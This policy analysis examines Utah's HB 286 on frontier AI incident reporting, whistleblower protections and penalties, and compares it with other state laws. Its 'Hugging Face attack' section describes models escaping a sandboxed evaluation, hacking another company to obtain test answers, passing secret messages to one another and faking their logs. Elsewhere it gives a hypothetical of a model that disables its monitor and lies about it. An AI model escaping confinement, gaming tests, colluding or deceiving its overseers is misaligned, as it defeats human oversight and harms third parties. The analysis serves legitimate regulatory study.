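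The Legislature did change the Office through HB 320 (Utah Legislature, 2026), which took effect on 6 May 2026, the day HB 286 would have. HB 320 added a second kind of agreement, which clarifies how an existing law applies to an AI product. It gave the Office no role in collecting incident reports from frontier developers.

HB 286 would have given a new job to an agency whose dealings with companies are mostly voluntary. Its staff know the subject, unlike those at most state agencies. But a company might have had to report a serious failure to the same people with whom it was negotiating relief from a rule.

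### Critical safety incidents

A safety incident is either a child safety incident, in which a chatbot has harmed a minor, or a critical safety incident. The Utah Legislature's text lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization, or the weights get out by accident;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage;
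3. people lose control of a frontier model, and this either causes death or bodily injury or demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk";
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An incident of the first kind would have been reportable even if nobody was hurt. An employee who copied the weights to her own laptop without permission would have triggered a report even if she deleted them an hour later. One reason to be this strict is that stolen weights can do harm long after the theft, when it is too late to get them back.

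As an example of the fourth, suppose a company uses a model to write code for training its successor. The model switches off a monitoring tool and tells the engineers that the tool is still running. If this showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely, the company would have had to report it. It would not have had to report the same behavior if its testers had set up the tool to see if the model would disable it. Without that exception, companies would have had a reason to avoid testing for deception.

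The bill does not define loss of control. The term could cover an agent that ignores one instruction to stop, though lawmakers presumably had something larger in mind. The requirement of injury or increased catastrophic risk would have excluded most trivial cases, but the company would still have made the first judgment about how serious an episode was.

HB 286 would have required a large frontier developer to report "a safety incident" that it discovered, but did not limit this duty to incidents involving the developer's own model or chatbot. Read literally, the bill would have required Google to tell Utah about a theft at Anthropic once Google learned of it. California's statute, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, avoids this problem by referring to incidents involving "its frontier models". A Utah court would probably have read the same limit into HB 286.

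### The deadlines

A company would have had to report a safety incident to the Office within 15 days after the day it discovered the incident. In addition to this report, the company would have had to tell an appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours if a critical safety incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Suppose HB 286 had become law and a thief had stolen the weights of an unreleased frontier model in March 2027.

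| Date | What happens | What the company would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The thief copies the weights | Nothing yet, because it does not know |
| 10 March | An engineer notices an unusual transfer | Report to the Office by 25 March, if this counts as discovery |
| 14 March | The security team confirms the theft | Report to the Office by 29 March, if discovery requires confirmation |
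| 16 March, 9 a.m. | The thief threatens to use the model to shut down a hospital's systems | Tell the police or another suitable agency by 9 a.m. on 17 March |

The bill does not define "discovery", so the company would have argued for the later of the two deadlines. That argument is reasonable if the engineer's alert was one of hundreds of false alarms, but much less so if the company left a credible alert unread for weeks.

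The last row also depends on a generous reading of HB 286, which gives a company 24 hours to report when it "discovers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk". In this example the company discovered the theft two days before anyone was in danger, so a literal reading could mean that the deadline had already passed, or that it never began. California's wording is better because its 24 hours start when the company discovers that the incident poses the risk.

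Reports of child safety incidents would have reached the state more slowly. Suppose a boy injures himself on 2 April after a chatbot encourages him to. His mother finds the conversation and complains to the company on 20 April, and an employee reads the transcript on 27 April. The report would have been due on 5 May if the complaint counted as discovery, or on 12 May if the company had to confirm the incident first, more than a month after the injury in either case.

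The 24-hour rule would not have applied to the boy, because it covers only critical safety incidents. If the company had learned on 2 April that its chatbot had badly distressed him and that he was still in immediate danger, HB 286 would have given it 15 days to report it. Many companies would have tried to get help sooner, but it is odd that a bill inspired by a teenager's death had no emergency rule for a child in danger when it had one for stolen model weights.

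California sets the same two deadlines as Utah's bill, but its ordinary reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters and homeland security. That agency seems better suited to receiving reports of an attack, while Utah's Office would have been better placed to work out what a chatbot had done wrong. New York's and Illinois's laws also provide for incident reporting, according to the think tank AEI's comparison of the three states.

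### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was the first serious test of California's reporting rules. It also shows what HB 286 might have added, because the Utah bill's definitions differ from California's.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an attack that began during a test of how good OpenAI's models were at hacking. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a network with no direct route to the internet. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch software from outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might be storing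 the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

Independent evaluators later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED, the attack did not qualify because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

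HB 286 would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that injures nobody, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and this part of the definition has no exception for tests. The state would have had a stronger argument than OpenAI that the incident demonstrated such a risk, because the models had escaped confinement and carried out a cyberattack that no human had approved, and the bill includes both among its routes to a catastrophe. OpenAI could have replied that breaking into one company falls far short of killing 50 people.

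The part on deception might also have applied. Its exception covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Faking activity logs is a different behavior, aimed at the people doing the monitoring.

It is harder to say when the 15 days would have started. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. But the outside investigators looked only at 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had promoted HB 286, said there was "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when". Because the reporting deadline would have run from discovery, it would have depended on the answer to that question, and the state would have needed internal records to find out.

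### California's record so far

Very little is known about the reports companies have filed in California during 2026. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state's annual summaries do not begin until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

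California's law also didn't cover other incidents. Mission Local lists later disclosures that models from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, as well as a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The emergency office responded that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but the state can't learn much about these incidents from a reporting system that receives no reports of them.

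California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the suit's allegation that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations, and that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. HB 286 would not necessarily have required OpenAI to report all of these incidents, because it covered a loss of control only if it injured someone or demonstrated increased catastrophic risk.

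OpenAI now wants a stronger law in California, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, likewise concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

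### Reports on internal use

Hugging Face's attackers included a model that OpenAI had not yet released. A law that required disclosure only at release would not have covered that model, which is the main reason to care about models that companies use only internally. These are often a company's most capable models, and engineers may run them without the safeguards added for customers.

HB 286 would have required companies to send the Office summaries of their internal risk assessments at least every three months. A company could have asked in writing for a different schedule, but the Office would have had to agree. California's rule is looser because it lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" and simply inform the state, according to the statute as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

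These summaries would have given Utah some warning of what companies were worried about, but not a running account of what the models did. A company could have sent a summary on 1 June, started using a much more capable model on 2 June and had until the end of August to mention it. If HB 286 had taken effect on 6 May 2026, as planned, the first summaries would apparently have been due in early August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

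A summary's usefulness also depends on the quality of the assessment behind it. California's equivalent duty was in force for months before the attack, so OpenAI had presumably sent the state at least one summary. Because these documents are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI identified the danger in it, or whether anyone at the emergency office would have known how to respond.

Boyd still favors this general approach. In September 2026 he told Utah lawmakers that recent hacking incidents had involved models unavailable to the public, so transparency was the best way to monitor them, according to KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?*. He added that "no one really knows" whether companies had disclosed all the problems.

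### Who could have read the reports

HB 286 would not have made incident reports or internal-use summaries public. The Office could have shared them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The bill would have allowed, but not required, the Office to consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security when sharing them.

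Utah's public records law, the Government Records Access and Management Act, lets people request documents that the state holds. Under HB 286, the Office could have classified a company's report as a protected record, but only if the report met a condition in the records law. This protection would have been less certain than California's blanket exemption. A company worried about its report becoming public would have had a reason to write as little as possible.

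The bill did less to protect children's privacy. A report on a child safety incident might describe a 14-year-old's most private conversations, but the list of risks the Office could consider before passing on a report did not include privacy. Other laws might have protected the child, but it would have been safer for the bill to require companies to leave out names.

The bill also said that the Office "may" make rules to create a mechanism for companies and members of the public to report incidents, so the public could have used one only if the Office set it up. This channel would have mattered most for child safety, since a parent often knows about an injury before the company does. It would have been separate from the protected channel for employees who report dangers.

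Beginning on 1 November 2027, the Office would have sent a legislative committee an annual report with anonymized totals from the reports it had received, along with recommendations for changing the law. Anonymity would have been difficult with perhaps five companies covered. If the totals had included one theft of model weights, for example, readers would have had only those few companies to suspect.

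The Office may no longer exist when the first report would have been due. The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) schedules the chapter that created the Office for repeal on 1 July 2027, four months earlier. HB 286 would have put the reporting duties in a separate chapter. If the repeal took effect, those duties would have remained, and companies would have had to report to an agency that had closed. The Legislature could easily have prevented this by extending the Office, but HB 286 did not include an extension.

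### Equivalent federal reporting

The Office could also have made rules for "alternate compliance procedures" if the federal government adopted reporting requirements or guidance substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, Utah's. Depending on those rules, a company might have sent Utah a copy of its federal report, or perhaps reported only to the federal government.

This would have saved companies from describing one incident in several formats, and Utah would have lost little if it still received the information. Deciding what counted as equivalent would have been difficult. A federal rule on stolen weights and cyberattacks would have covered nothing about children, so it would have made sense to accept it only for critical safety incidents. As Mission Local notes, the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the clause might have gone unused for some time.

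### Could the Office have coped?

Critical safety incidents would probably have been few enough that a small staff could read the reports, though perhaps not investigate the incidents. Child safety incidents could have been far more numerous, because HB 286 did not limit them to incidents in Utah.

Take ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, the figure from the lawsuits. Suppose that 5% of them were minors, and that one minor in 1,000 had a conversation in a given week that showed serious distress:

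700,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 35,000 conversations a week

Both rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. If an employee spent ten minutes on each conversation, the company would have needed about 146 people working 40 hours a week, and many more if its software also flagged harmless conversations. But HB 286 did not require companies to search for incidents, so a company that waited for complaints would have had much less to read.

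Suppose, again as a guess, that in one of every 100 of these conversations the chatbot had harmed the child in the way the bill describes. The company would have had to send the Office 350 reports a week, or about 18,000 a year. At half an hour each, reading them would have taken more than four full-time employees, equal to nearly half the people on the Office's staff page. The state estimated the revised bill's ongoing cost at $105,000 a year, which would have paid for perhaps one more employee.

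If a court had limited the bill to users in Utah, the problem would have almost disappeared. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so perhaps 680,000 of ChatGPT's 68 million American users live there. The same assumptions give 34 worrying conversations a week and about 18 reports a year. A tenfold error in any of the rates would change these totals tenfold, but the worldwide figure would still be about a thousand times the Utah one. Adding a few words to limit the duty to children in Utah would have helped the Office more than any plausible increase in its budget.

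## Protections for employees who report dangers

If an AI company hides an incident or breaks its own safety plan, its employees may be the only people who know. Many of them have signed confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal what they learn at work, or non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticize the company. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and dropped the terms. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) traces the protections in California's law to concerns raised by employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies.

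Part 2 of HB 286 would have protected employees who made a written report to the state or used an internal process at the company.

### Reporting to the Office

An employee who wrote to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would have needed to "reasonably believe" that an act either violated Part 1 of the bill or posed a specific and substantial threat to public health or safety or to a minor's health or safety. The belief could have been wrong, as long as a sensible person with the same information would have found it credible.

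The bill would have protected employees who reported a danger even if no law had been broken. Suppose an engineer finds that a model is very good at helping human hackers attack hospitals. The bill does not count this as a catastrophic risk, because people direct the attacks, and the company may be following its safety plan exactly. The engineer would still have been protected for reporting it. A serious danger to a single child would also have qualified.

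However, the bill defines a "reporter" as someone who provides information "relating to a violation", so a company could have argued that the engineer was not a reporter. A court would probably have rejected that argument, because accepting it would leave the words about public health and safety without any effect.

A more serious problem is that an employee's report to the Office had to follow procedures the Office had set by rule, and the bill gave the Office no deadline for setting them. An employee who wrote to the Office before then might not have been protected.

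The Office could not have disclosed information likely to reveal a reporter's identity, except when presenting evidence to a grand jury or sharing information with witnesses or defendants in a criminal investigation. The exceptions did not mention civil lawsuits, which the state would have used to enforce Part 1. If an engineer's account was the main evidence that a company had broken its plan, the Office might have been unable to use it without identifying her, and the bill did not say whether she could consent to being identified.

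### Reporting inside the company

Large frontier developers would also have had to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. These reports could have covered much the same subjects, except that the danger had to come from the company's own activities. The employee would have needed only to believe in good faith that the danger or violation existed. A junior engineer who misread a chart and sincerely concluded that a model could design a nerve agent would have met this standard, even if any experienced colleague would have seen the mistake.

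The company would have had to update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it had taken. At least once a quarter, it would also have had to share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee had accused. To update an employee who had reported anonymously, a company would have needed something like a website where employees could check on a numbered case.

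The bill did not define a "reasonable" process. California's law uses the same word, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees may not trust a channel run by the company's own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company. The institute also warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and that California does not expressly forbid them to try. Utah's bill did not expressly forbid it either, and anonymity would have given little protection to an employee who reported a test result that only three people had seen.

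HB 286 also did not expressly provide a way to enforce this duty to set up an internal process. The attorney general's civil penalties applied only to Part 1, and an employee could sue only over retaliation or a contract that blocked reports.

### What companies could not have done

Every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, would have had to refrain from punishing an employee for:

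- giving information to the Office as a reporter;
- starting, testifying in or assisting an investigation or legal action related to information given to the Office, if the employee was a reporter;
- giving information through an internal reporting process that the company had established.

The bill would have barred employers from firing, threatening, harassing or otherwise discriminating against employees who reported dangers, in ways that affected their jobs. It mentions pay, conditions, location and promotions, among other things, so punishing an engineer by transferring her to a distant office would have counted. The same protection would have applied if someone the employee had authorized, such as a lawyer, made the report. Employees would have had to act lawfully, so one who broke into her manager's email to find evidence might have lost the protection.

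A company also could not have made or enforced a policy or contract that prevented employees from doing these things. The ban on enforcement would have applied to confidentiality agreements that employees had already signed. It would not have cancelled the rest of those agreements, so an employee who reported a danger to the Office could still have breached one by describing the danger to a friend.

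Most people who are worried about something at work start by telling their boss, but that conversation might not have counted as "an internal reporting process" under HB 286. California's law expressly protects a report to a person with authority over the employee. Under HB 286, a company could have argued that an engineer who raised a concern in a meeting had not used a protected channel. Smaller frontier developers would not have had to set up an internal process, so their employees might have had no protected way to raise a concern inside the company.

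Similarly, if one engineer reported a danger to the Office and a colleague later confirmed her account to investigators, the colleague would have been protected only if he also qualified as a reporter, which required a written report of his own.

### Who and what the bill left out

HB 286 would not have protected disclosures to the press, Congress, federal agencies or even Utah's attorney general, who would have brought the lawsuits against companies. Its ban on restrictive contracts had the same limit, so a contract that stopped an employee from calling the FBI about a stolen model would not have violated the ban. The bill left existing rights in place, and other laws might have protected such a call, but an employee would have needed a lawyer to determine whether they did.

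Leaving out the press is defensible, because a newspaper might publish details that help someone misuse a model, and a company has an interest in keeping its secrets from competitors. Those reasons are much weaker for federal agencies, which would often be better able than a small state office to deal with a stolen model or a weapons risk.

Contractors were probably excluded too. The bill defines an employee as someone who performs a service for pay "under a contract of hire" for a frontier developer. An independent contractor could have argued that he fit this definition, but courts generally treat contractors and employees differently, and "contract of hire" suggests employment. A tester employed by an outside laboratory would have had an even weaker case, because he works for the laboratory. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, AI companies often use contractors to look for dangerous behavior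 in their models, so the bill may have left out some of the people most likely to find it.

The bill is also written for current employees. An engineer who was fired for making a report could have sued, because she was an employee when she made it. It is much less clear whether she could have sued if she had resigned, written to the Office a month later and then lost her shares. A contract that restricted only former employees might also have escaped the ban, which covers contracts that would prevent "an employee" from reporting. Such a contract would be close to the practice that caused the dispute over OpenAI's agreements. Adding the words "or former employee" to the bill would have fixed the problem.

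### False and frivolous reports

An employee would have lost protection by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement, using a false document or disclosing false or frivolous information. Honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness would not have removed protection.

Suppose an engineer reports a log in which a model appears to disable its monitoring, and the log turns out to come from a simulation. She would have kept her protection if nothing in the log showed that it was simulated. But if two colleagues had told her that it probably was, and she had reported it as a real event without checking, the company would have had a good argument that she was reckless.

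"Frivolous" is harder to apply. It seems to cover information that is true but trivial, such as a typo in a published safety plan. A company might also have called a report frivolous because the danger it described was unlikely, and many serious warnings about AI concern unlikely dangers.

Read literally, the exception would also have removed an employee's protection for a single reckless falsehood in an otherwise true and important report. A fairer rule would have applied only when the falsehood was material to the report.

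### Suing the employer

An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for damages, a court order against the company, or both. She would have had to show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the company acted against her because she had used or intended to use one of the protected channels. The word "intended" would have helped an engineer whose manager fired her after finding a draft of her report, but it appears only in the rule on proof, not in the ban on retaliation.

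The time limits for suing are poorly drafted. An employee could not have sued more than four years after the violation "or" two years after she knew, or should have known, the important facts. Suppose a company had fired an engineer on 1 June 2026 and she had known the reason that day. She would have had until 1 June 2028 to sue if both limits applied, but until 1 June 2030 if she needed to meet only one. The earlier date fits the wording better, because a lawsuit in 2029 would have come more than two years after she knew the facts. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, has similar wording but adds "whichever occurs last". HB 286 should also have specified whether the earlier or later deadline applied.

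If an employee won her case, a court could have ordered the company to give her her job back with the same benefits and seniority. It could also have awarded her double back pay with interest, actual damages, and legal costs, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. The court could have combined these remedies as it saw fit.

For example, suppose an engineer who earned $300,000 a year wins her case 18 months after her dismissal, having had no other work:

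$300,000 × 1.5 = $450,000 in back pay

$450,000 × 2 = $900,000

Interest and legal fees would have been added to this. If she had earned $200,000 elsewhere in the meantime, a court would usually have subtracted it from her back pay, but the bill did not specify whether to do so before or after doubling. Subtracting first gives $500,000, and subtracting afterwards gives $700,000. The bill also did not specify whether back pay included shares, which can be worth more than salary at an AI company.

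An award of $900,000 would have mattered to the engineer, but it is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. Such a company would probably have worried more about information becoming public at trial.

### How other laws compare

California's law protects fewer people than HB 286 would have when they report a danger that involves no violation of law. It protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI says it is unclear whether this includes everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, so an employee who foresaw 40 deaths would not have this protection. Any employee in California can report a violation of law, but a chatbot can be dangerous to children without violating one. HB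 286 would have covered all of a company's employees and set no minimum number of casualties.

California makes it much easier for an employee to prove retaliation. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, she has to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

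Suppose a company fires an engineer three weeks after she makes a report, and she also had a poor performance review. The judge concludes that the report played a part, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway. In California she would win, because 60% falls well short of clear and convincing evidence. Under HB 286 she would probably have lost, since courts often read "because" to mean that the dismissal would not have happened without the report. Employers rarely record that they fired someone for speaking up, so this difference could have decided many cases.

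New York's frontier AI law has no employee protections. They were removed from the bill before the Legislature passed it in June 2025. The version it passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains no such section, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendment removed it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the sponsor's office considered most or all of the section unnecessary because of the state's general labor law.

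That argument has some force. The general law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers every industry and expressly includes former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports to public bodies, including Congress, about violations of law or substantial and specific dangers to the public. Its main drawback is that employees must usually try to raise the matter with a supervisor before going to the government, with exceptions for imminent dangers and risks to a minor's welfare. HB 286 would have let employees go straight to the Office.

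Illinois copied California's rules for covered employees but left out its burden-of-proof rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee, not only covered employees, who reports a violation of the frontier AI law in good faith. That act already protected good-faith reports to the government about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

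The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees across the AI industry. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records that it was referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from warning the federal government. The bill would bar companies from making employees waive their rights by contract, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could sue if the department did not act. As in Utah's bill, the remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

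The federal bill has made little progress. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chair to support the bill. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* still showed it in committee in June 2026, and it seems not to have moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

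| | Which workers | Government bodies they can tell | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 286 | All employees of frontier developers | The Office | Specific and substantial threats to the public or to a minor |
| California's frontier law | Covered employees | State attorney general, federal authorities | Catastrophic risks only |
| New York's general labor law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Any public body, including Congress | Substantial and specific dangers to the public |
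| Illinois's frontier law | Covered employees | State emergency agency, state attorney general, federal authorities | Catastrophic risks only |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees | Congress, Justice Department | Failures to respond to substantial dangers from AI |

### Would the counterclaim have deterred honest reports?

HB 286 would have let a company file a counterclaim for its legal fees if an employee sued it. The court could have awarded those fees if the lawsuit had no reasonable basis, or if the employee had lost protection by making a false or frivolous report.

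An employee would not have had to pay merely because she lost the case. An engineer whose company fired her soon after an honest report would nearly always have had a reasonable basis for suing, even if the company later produced a convincing explanation. Under a similar rule in New York's general labor law, a court may make an employee pay if her lawsuit "was without basis in law or in fact". Companies also need some protection against employees who invent a safety concern when they are about to be fired for something else.

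But Utah courts could already award fees against someone who brought a meritless case in bad faith. HB 286 did not require bad faith, so an employee who sincerely misjudged the strength of her case could have had to pay. Allowing fees for false reports is more worrying, because she could have owed them even if the company had retaliated. The company's lawyers would have had a reason to search her report for any statement they could call reckless.

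A company could also have filed the counterclaim in every case, so the threat would have begun before any judge looked at the evidence. If the company spent $800,000 on lawyers, the engineer in the earlier example would have risked more than two and a half years' salary, possibly while unemployed. Even a 5% chance of that would make many people settle or give up.

The clause would probably have deterred some lawsuits, including a few valid ones with weak evidence of the company's motive. It seems less likely to have stopped many people from reporting. An employee deciding whether to write to the Office would think first about losing her job and her shares, and she would risk paying fees only if she later sued. The heavier burden of proof would probably have discouraged more employees than the counterclaim, because it would have affected every case. Limiting the counterclaim to lawsuits brought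 in bad faith would have removed most of the risk to honest employees, with little loss to companies.

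## Penalties and who would have enforced them

Employees could have sued over retaliation, but Utah's attorney general would have enforced the Part 1 rules on plans, summaries, honesty and incident reports. A court could have fined a large frontier developer as much as $1 million the first time it broke any of these rules, and as much as $3 million each time after that. Some coverage mentioned only the $1 million figure, though TechBuzz News gave both.

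### A case from start to finish

Suppose a company promises in its public safety plan that an outside laboratory will test each new frontier model for biological risk before release. In March 2027 the company skips the test to keep up with a rival, and it falsely states in its published summary that outside evaluators took part.

An employee might have told the Office, or a reader might have noticed that the summary named no laboratory. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already tried this kind of comparison in California. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". Utah's courts would have faced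 similar arguments, because the state would have been enforcing promises the companies had worded themselves.

The victim of an attack by AI agents sometimes learns of it before the developer does. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later.

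The attorney general would have sued "on behalf of the office". The bill did not say whether he could sue if the Office, which also negotiates agreements with AI companies, did not want to. It also gave neither a specific power to demand documents before suing, so they would have had to rely on other laws.

Even with that power, investigating a developer can be difficult. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office now alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

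Utah would have had to prove in court that the company broke the rules but, for most duties, not that it did so intentionally. In the example, Utah would have needed to show only that the plan promised a test and that no test took place. The false summary would have been a second violation.

The judge could then have chosen any amount up to the cap. HB 286 listed no factors for choosing the amount, so a plan posted a day late and a concealed theft of model weights would have had the same $1 million maximum for a first violation. Illinois, by contrast, ties the amount to the severity of the violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

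### Where the money would have gone

Under the introduced bill, penalties would have gone into the state's General Fund. The first substitute would have created an account within the General Fund, the AI Transparency Enforcement Restricted Account, that the state could have used only for listed purposes. The attorney general would have collected the penalties, the Division of Finance would have deposited them, and the Legislature would have decided how much money to release.

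Any money released would have gone back to the attorney general for investigations, lawyers, expert witnesses and equipment. Neither the Office, which would have read the incident reports, nor the family of an injured child would have been entitled to a share.

Funding an agency with the fines it collects can give it a reason to seek more of them. The need for the Legislature's approval would have partly guarded against this. New York and Illinois avoid the problem by charging large developers fees to cover administration, which also bring in money when no one breaks the law.

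The new account changed the bill's estimated finances considerably. The table compares the Utah Legislature's fiscal notes for the introduced bill and the first substitute. The figures are yearly amounts from fiscal year 2027, which began in July 2026.

| | Introduced bill | First substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the Department of Commerce | $208,000 | $105,000 |
| Cost to the attorney general | None listed | $122,700 |
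| Total cost | $208,000 | $227,700 |
| Income from penalties | None counted | $1,000,000 |
| Net effect on state funds | −$208,000 | +$772,300 |

The table leaves out the department's one-time cost of $54,800, which was the same in both versions. The substitute would have cost the General Fund less, but total spending would have been $19,700 a year higher. The analysts seem to have moved the cost of lawsuits from the department to the attorney general and charged it to the new account.

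The analysts arrived at $1 million of income by assuming that one company a year would commit a first violation and pay the maximum. With only about five companies covered, there would have been no first-time violators left after about five years. The state would also have had to discover a violation, win the case and collect the money by June 2027, less than 14 months after the bill's effective date. The analysts had to enter some figure, and this one is better read as a placeholder than as a forecast. If every company had obeyed the law, the account would have been empty, and the Legislature would have had to find the attorney general's $122,700 elsewhere.

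That sum might have paid for one lawyer. California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight, not counting Bonta.

### What counts as one violation

Five violations would have cost a company at most $13 million:

$1 million + (4 × $3 million) = $13 million

This assumes that "subsequent" means later in time, which is the simpler reading. If it means after a court has already penalized the company, five violations in a first lawsuit would all be first violations, with a maximum total penalty of $5 million. A company facing the larger penalty would have argued for that reading.

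The bill also did not say whether a continuing breach would count as one violation or as a new violation each day. A company that published its child protection plan 30 days late would have faced a maximum penalty of $1 million under the first reading and $88 million under the second ($1 million plus 29 × $3 million). The lower figure is more likely, because legislatures that want daily penalties usually provide for them expressly. New York does so for companies that operate without filing their disclosure statements, a penalty Morrison Foerster puts at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

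Each incident that a company hid would naturally count as a separate violation, because the bill required companies to report "a safety incident". A company that knew of 100 incidents in which its chatbot had harmed a child, and reported none of them, could have owed $298 million. This is probably the only part of the bill that could have produced penalties large enough to worry a company like Google.

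### No cure period, court orders or private suits

Some laws give a company a cure period, a set time to fix a violation before the state can sue. Utah's consumer privacy law allows 30 days. HB 286 had no cure period, so a company that filed a required report one day late could have faced a lawsuit. A cure period would have made sense for late reports but not for false statements, because a company could have lied until it was caught and then avoided a lawsuit by correcting the statement.

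More seriously, the bill gave the attorney general no stated power to make a company comply. In the example, he could have won $4 million for the two violations while the company went on selling a model that no outside laboratory had tested. The section on the restricted account mentions money from "other relief", so the drafters may have expected judges to grant more than penalties. A judge might also have ordered the test under a court's general powers, but a state that wants a dangerous model tested shouldn't have to depend on that.

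The bill neither created nor ruled out a private right to sue over violations of Part 1. Courts seldom infer such a right when a legislature has assigned enforcement to a public official, so a parent whose child was harmed by an undisclosed risk probably could not have sued under HB 286 itself.

### The gap for smaller developers

The bill would have banned misleading statements by every frontier developer, but its penalty section covers only "a large frontier developer". A smaller laboratory, with $300 million in revenue, would have broken the law but owed no penalty if it announced that its new model posed no biological risk after its own testers had used the model to obtain working instructions for growing a pathogen.

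The attorney general might have used general consumer protection law if the statement misled customers. Otherwise, the state could have done little to enforce the ban against the laboratory until its revenue reached $500 million. Even then, the state could have penalized the laboratory only for statements it made, or left on its website, from the following year onward.

Deleting the word "large" from the penalty section would have closed the gap. Part 1 prohibited smaller developers only from misleading the public, so the change would not have exposed them to penalties for anything else.

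### Start date and other laws

HB 286 would have taken effect on 6 May 2026, two months after the session closed, with no phase-in. Large frontier developers would have needed their public safety and child protection plans on their websites that day. They could have adapted the public safety plans from the frameworks they had written for California, but they had no such starting point for the child protection plans. Illinois, by contrast, gave companies about a year and a half between the governor's signature and the duty to publish a safety framework.

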